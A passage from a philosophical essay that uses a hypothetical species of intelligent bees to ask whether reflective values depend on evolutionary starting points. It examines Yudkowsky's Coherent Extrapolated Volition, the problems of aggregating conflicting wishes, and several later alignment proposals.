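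If the only other species were one kind of bee, the human might weight each species' values equally, and killing would then have a value of zero. But if two species of intelligent bee had these values, equal weights would make *q* equal to 2/3. Killing would then be better than doing nothing, and also better than rearing fewer drones if that secured less than 2/7 of the benefit. The number of bee species would therefore change her mind about killing. She could instead count individuals, or weight each species by how likely it was to evolve, and each method might give a different result. Contingency doesn't determine which method she should use, or whether she should count species that never existed.

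Many people think that others should be free to live by their own values. If such bees really existed, someone who thinks this would have a reason to take their wishes into account. That reason would come from her own values, and a bee who lacked those values would not have to consider her wishes in return. The same principle would also give her a reason to consider what the drones wanted.

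## What this implies for extrapolating humanity's values

The human who wondered how much weight to give the bees' values was deciding only for herself. The stakes are higher if someone wants to build a machine that acts on what people would value after reflection. Yudkowsky's (2004) *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV) is the best-known proposal of this kind. He argued that if programmers could give a very powerful AI any goal they liked, they should have it work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act on that.

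### What the procedure extrapolates

Yudkowsky begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would do what he asked without helping him, so Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is for box B. Railton uses much the same idea in his example of Lonnie, who craves milk when he needs clear fluids.

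CEV also changes more than people's knowledge, since it is what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured further in one another's company. The wish to be a better person can make a large difference. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but says he is protecting others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a hope that would deepen as he matured. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. People mature together in the extrapolation because they influence one another. An AI that imagined each person deciding alone in a padded cell would miss the social forces that make people kinder.

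The extrapolation may give no clear answer. Fred's later wishes may depend on chance, contradict one another, or be so far from his present outlook that nobody could explain them to him. Yudkowsky wants the AI to be cautious in such cases, and much more willing to prevent things than to bring them about. If there were an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

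Under Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI would extrapolate the wishes of the people alive when it started, about six billion in 2004. Chimpanzees would have no say at first, though the extrapolated humans could vote to include them in a later round. Those humans could also replace the whole procedure. Yudkowsky presents CEV as a way to ask humanity what it wants such an AI to do, and he thinks the answer may well be something other than CEV.

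### When people's wishes conflict

Yudkowsky expects knowledge and clear thinking to remove many disagreements. He also argues that hatreds tend to cancel out while benevolence adds up. Suppose two enemy groups of equal size each give their own welfare a weight of 1 and the other's a weight of −1. The weights on each group's welfare then add up to zero. If a third group of the same size wishes both well, with a weight of 1 for each, both totals rise to 1 and the AI has reason to help both. But this depends on how strong the hatred is. If each enemy gave the other's welfare a weight of −3, the totals would be 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, and the AI would have reason to harm both.

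The outcome depends on how strong and settled people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong and settled wish of 10 per cent of humanity might block a weak and confused preference of 60 per cent. Two days later he revised this part of the proposal. He feared that if every change required compromise, people would find it too hard to replace a flawed first procedure, so he now wanted a side that won strongly enough to be able to rewrite the procedure entirely. This leaves minorities with less protection. Yudkowsky worries that perhaps only 20 per cent of people would care about kindness even after extrapolation. The others might then let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, since the majority would lose nothing by it.

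Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, is more hopeful because it gives more weight to how strongly people feel. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world of plenty, so a small, determined minority should be able to prevent it. For example, if 80 of every 100 people each gained 1 from permitting cruelty and the other 20 each lost 10, the result would be a net loss of 120 (80 − 200 = −120).

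However, a rule that takes account of strong wishes can also give power to people whose strong wishes are terrible. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting this problem in one bargaining scheme, in which a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if the parties fail to agree. Suppose that 1 per cent of people strongly want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good. Even if every other dictator would bring about the best outcome, choosing a dictator at random is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the rest of humanity, which is worse than an empty universe. Everyone else would do better to let the 1 per cent use everything as they pleased, in return for a promise not to create the hell.

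Different rules for combining the same people's extrapolated wishes could therefore lead to very different futures, and someone has to choose the first rule before the extrapolation begins. Yudkowsky accepts that different first choices might lead to different final procedures, each best by its own standard. He would be content with any of them that produced a good place to live.

Humanity may also turn out to want nothing coherent. Yudkowsky says the AI should then stop, visibly and safely, rather than invent an answer. On Arbital's account, people would agree about some matters and not others. If nearly everyone would want to avoid being turned into paperclips but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent that outcome and not intervene over toppings. This division is sensible, but it is unclear how much would fall on each side. Creatures of almost any kind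 would want to avoid their own destruction, but their ideas of a good life, which matter more to people than pizza toppings do, might differ much more.

### Why the answer would be a human one

Everything in the procedure starts from human attitudes. Yudkowsky says that the extrapolation has to begin with a person's present self, and the AI learns even what counts as wiser from her own judgement. He notes how much this matters for infants. Parents expect a baby to become a human adult, but a six-month-old has no such wish. If the AI extrapolated only from the baby's own attitudes, it might produce a mind quite unlike an adult human's.

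CEV takes the *A* in the earlier function *R*(*A*, *F*) from living humans. If different species would reach different values on reflection, CEV's output is specific to humans, and intelligent bees who built such a machine would get a different result. Yudkowsky distinguishes what is human from what is "humane", meaning what we, as humans, wish we were, and the bees' machine would presumably aim at what bees wish they were.

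A creature that wants to become better still starts from the values it already has, because those values are why it wants to change. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, imagines a pill that would stop us caring about babies and perhaps make us enjoy killing them. We would refuse it even for a reward, because we would decide using the values the pill would destroy. Sekatskaya uses the example to argue that an advanced AI might choose to keep a moral sense it could delete. A bee devoted to her hive might likewise refuse a pill that would make her love her brothers. A value can therefore survive reflection because we use it to judge whether to keep it, though this doesn't always happen. Fred's hatred would not survive, because he also wants to be rid of it.

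A realist may see it as a serious defect that CEV's result depends on human values. She wants the machine to do what is really right, so she can rely on CEV only if humans would come to recognise what that is. Yudkowsky says CEV will take into account any moral argument so compelling that every open-minded human must accept it, but this covers only truths that humans could be brought to accept. If humans and bees would end up with different values on reflection, the realist knows that at least one species' machine would be acting on false values. Street's argument suggests that neither species could find out whether its own were the false ones by examining them.

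A moral realist might prefer to tell the AI to do what is right. Arbital objects that the programmers have to give the AI a question it can compute, and the word "right" doesn't specify one. Sekatskaya is more sympathetic to the idea. She reasons that a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial would all accept the same mathematical proof, so they might also come to agree about morality if moral truths are like mathematical ones. She thinks this has a decent chance of happening but isn't certain, because it remains unclear which moral values are real and how anyone discovers them.

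An anti-realist thinks there are no moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes, so she doesn't have to worry that extrapolating humanity's values will miss them. She may want exactly the values humans would endorse on reflection, even if a species that evolved differently would reject them. But on most anti-realist views, her reasons depend on her own attitudes, and humanity's combined wishes are not the same as hers. She might therefore ask why the machine should extrapolate anyone else's values.

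Yudkowsky argues that programmers deserve no larger say than other people, and that extrapolating everyone's values gives people less reason to fight over the machine. He supports this by imagining what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who sincerely wanted to avoid ruining the future. Telling them to adopt his values would be useless, but he could tell them to distrust their present opinions and extrapolate the values of all humanity. He thinks they would give him the same advice. Arbital adds that people can agree to include everyone more easily before anyone knows what the machine will conclude.

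If bees were programming an AI to follow extrapolated bee values, we would surely advise them to include humans' values too, and perhaps those of the drones. It is hard to see why we should then include only our own species. Yudkowsky would extrapolate the values of all humans out of fairness and suspicion of his own judgement, and these reasons do not obviously exclude other species. He might answer that extrapolated humans can choose to include other species later, but the bees could say the same about including us. The difference at present is practical, since we have to reach agreement with other people but not with bees. An anti-realist can accept CEV as a compromise with the people she lives among. How much she gives up depends on how far humans would agree after reflection.

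### Whether humans would agree

In a 2008 essay on the "psychological unity of humankind", Yudkowsky argued that all humans must share nearly the same complex mental machinery. Sexual reproduction shuffles the parents' genes, so a mechanism that needs many genes works reliably only if almost everybody has all of them. The 2004 text relies on a similar idea when it calls our shared emotional psychology an invisible background assumption in our dealings with one another.

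This is a good argument that humans have the same kinds of attitude, but it does not show that those attitudes are equally strong in everyone. Two people can both be capable of loyalty and sympathy but weigh them differently. A gene that makes an existing emotion slightly stronger can vary from person to person without causing a malfunction. The human and the bee in the earlier example had the same two concerns and disagreed only because they weighed them differently. Arbital itself considers it unlikely that every human has the same implicit moral questions.

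Carlsmith raises two further difficulties. In *On the limits of idealized values*, he points out that even one person can be idealized in many ways, that the resulting selves might disagree, and that there may be nothing to determine which one's advice the person should follow. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), he extends an argument about AI to humans. Yudkowsky and others fear that a very powerful AI whose values differed slightly from ours would create a future almost worthless to us. Carlsmith asks why another human's values would be any safer if they also differed slightly from one's own after reflection. Anyone who trusts humans in general but not AI needs a reason to expect human values to end up close enough together.

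Small differences in values do not always have large effects, however. Suppose one person values a galaxy full of music at 1.01 and a galaxy full of mathematics at 1, and another person values them the other way round. If the first person fills every galaxy with music, the second still gets about 99 per cent of the most he could have had. The result is much worse if a good future needs several ingredients at once and someone's values leave one out. A universe full of music with nobody to hear it might be worth nothing. Carlsmith's argument is therefore stronger if humans disagree after reflection about such essential ingredients than if they disagree only about proportions.

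People's values differ widely today. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, cite UNICEF estimates that about 30 per cent of adults worldwide think a child needs physical punishment to grow up properly, and that about 80 per cent of children between 2 and 14 experience violent discipline in a given month. They also cite surveys in which large majorities in many countries reject homosexuality. These figures are better evidence of current disagreement than of where reflection would lead, because some parents might give up hitting their children once they knew how it affected them.

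In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) reject the idea that a society has some deep, perhaps hidden, objective that everyone's better self would endorse, and that all disagreement therefore comes down to misunderstanding. They cite Yudkowsky's proposal in connection with this idea. In their view, societies contain disagreements that "cannot be argued away", and hold together because their members share ways of settling conflicts. They also suspect that an attempt to align everyone would end with one group imposing its values on others.

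People might agree after ideal reflection even though their societies need courts and customs, since actual arguments end long before anyone has full information. But Leibo and colleagues show that people can live together without a shared objective, so whether one exists matters less in practice. If people would still disagree after reflection, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would give each of us less than our own reflection would recommend.

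### What another species' future would be worth

People who expect species to diverge have to decide how bad it would be if another species' reflection shaped the future instead of ours. The few published answers are judgements that nobody has the evidence to test.

In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), Paul Christiano discussed whether we might welcome an AI that flourished on its own terms without sharing our goals, as we might welcome a civilization that had evolved elsewhere. He guessed that an AI of this kind would recover about 25 per cent of the value we would otherwise lose by building an AI without our goals, though he said further thought might move the figure to zero or above 90 per cent. His guess is about AI in general, so it gives no direct estimate for a species that evolved as we did.

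Nate Soares gave a reason for pessimism in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022). Selection could have made our ancestors cooperate in many ways, and he argues that kindness as we know it depended on details of their minds and surroundings. He was mainly warning against assuming that an AI would be kind, but Levy and Levy's remark about parents who feed their young for different reasons suggests that his point also applies to other species. An evolved species would at least have faced some of the same pressures as our ancestors, whereas an AI need not have.

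In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider it unlikely that most people will come to accept the right moral views and act on them. They place more hope in a future where some people do so and then trade with the rest. If they are right about humans, who share a common ancestry, we should expect even less agreement among creatures that don't. But they are predicting what societies will actually do, and people can fail to converge in practice because they never reflect properly.

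The expected worth of another species' future depends on the chance *c* that the species would reach our values and the worth *v* of its future if it did not, on a scale where a future shaped by our own reflection is worth 1. The expected worth is *c* + (1 − *c*)*v*. If *c* is 0.1, the total is 0.1 when *v* is zero and 0.82 when *v* is 0.8. Someone who thinks convergence very unlikely may therefore still think well of another species' future, if she values lives she would not choose for herself. A person who cares mainly that conscious creatures get what they want might give a universe of contented bees a high value, while someone who thinks it a grave wrong to let the drones starve might give it a negative one.

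### Proposals that rely less on the endpoint

Arbital advises against making CEV the goal of anyone's first advanced AI, because even its terms are hard to specify. It suggests that builders start with an AI that performs a limited task. Several papers from 2026 go further and try to do without an extrapolated endpoint.

Kazeev and Phan want AI systems to pursue competence, which means solving the user's problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Systems could adapt to different cultures only within those limits. For example, a system might give different advice about caring for elderly parents in different countries, but it would not help anyone pay a bribe, even where bribery is normal. They object that CEV still defines correctness by what humanity would want. If extrapolated humans approved of some well-meant lies, a system that followed CEV would tell those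 lies, while the system Kazeev and Phan propose would refuse to.

Kazeev and Phan defend accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness as limits that are useful for almost any set of goals, much as Rawls thought some goods were useful whatever else a person wanted. Accuracy and competence are part of the idea of knowing more and thinking better, so they are less contingent than most values, and an intelligent bee would want them too. But all four limits concern means, and an assistant that observed them could still help the workers expel their brothers if the hive's laws permitted it. Kazeev and Phan concede that support for honesty and lawfulness is not guaranteed, since a creature can sometimes achieve its aims by lying. They are relying on a value they hold now when they refuse to let even extrapolated wishes override honesty.

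In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose to leave more of the decision to users. They argue that AI should support human flourishing without imposing an idealized conception of the good life. One person might choose a system that simply follows instructions, and another a system that helps her keep to her long-term aims. They want many institutions to oversee AI, so that no single one decides what flourishing is. Actual people would then reflect at their own pace, and nobody would have to predict their conclusions. This approach still needs a way to settle disputes between communities, and it does little for members whom a community ignores. For example, the workers in a hive could define flourishing without asking the drones.

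Sekatskaya argues that even ethicists don't agree on a list of values for AI to follow. She thinks an AI might come to share our values because they are objectively true or because any society of cooperating agents would need them. For example, she thinks a social species would probably die out without a rule against killing members of one's own group. Honeybee colonies complicate this argument, because they survive winter partly by driving some of their own members out to die. A species may need to limit killing within the group without protecting every member.

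Since neither route to shared values is certain to work, Sekatskaya proposes a social contract between humans and advanced AI systems that could hold even if their values differed. Like Gauthier's agreements, it would be most secure for those with something to offer in return.

### Varying the starting attitudes

One could test which results of an extrapolation depend on its starting attitudes by varying those attitudes while keeping the facts and the rule for reflection fixed. Yudkowsky suggests something similar, but he would vary the procedure rather than the starting attitudes. If the first attempt yields nothing coherent, he would allow the AI to extrapolate over a different distance or take the steps in another order.

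Suppose, for example, that rearing fewer drones gives the hive 80 per cent of the benefit of killing them, so *p* = 0.8. As before, *h* is the weight a creature gives to the hive's welfare, *s* is the weight it gives to suffering, and doing nothing has a value of zero.

| Starting weights | Kill the drones (*h* − *s*) | Rear fewer (0.8*h*) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: *h* = 1, *s* = 3 | −2 | 0.8 | Rear fewer |
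| Equal weights: *h* = 2, *s* = 2 | 0 | 1.6 | Rear fewer |
| Bee: *h* = 3, *s* = 1 | 2 | 2.4 | Rear fewer |
| Harsher bee: *h* = 3.5, *s* = 0.5 | 3 | 2.8 | Kill |
| Indifferent bee: *h* = 4, *s* = 0 | 4 | 3.2 | Kill |

All five creatures would do something to limit the number of drones. The choice to spare them persists only while *s* is more than a fifth of *h*.

A serious test would vary many attitudes, such as partiality to relatives, concern for outsiders and respect for rank. It could begin with the range found among living people and then move on to attitudes that only another species might have. CEV could give a result with some confidence if it held across the human range, even if it changed with the attitudes of another species. If a result changed with small differences between people, that would be a reason for the machine to leave the matter alone. The test would measure only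 how much difference each attitude makes to the result, whereas de Lazari-Radek and Singer's filter discards attitudes because selection explains them.

Its results would depend on which starting points we included. In the table, sparing the drones looks fairly robust if we leave out the last two bees and fragile if we add more like them. Counting how many starting points lead to each result would not settle the matter because, as in the cake simulations, a percentage of possible starting points is not a probability, and nobody knows which minds evolution could produce. The rule for reflection might also create agreement that the creatures would not have reached on their own. Nobody can yet extrapolate the values of even one person, and anyone who modelled the bee would have to rely on human guesses about her.

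A realist could not treat a value's persistence as proof that it is true, since all the creatures in the test might share the same mistake. Almost any evolved species would value its own survival, for instance, whether or not survival is good. An anti-realist need not give up a value that fails the test, such as parents' special love for their own children, which might fail if the test included a species that abandons its eggs.
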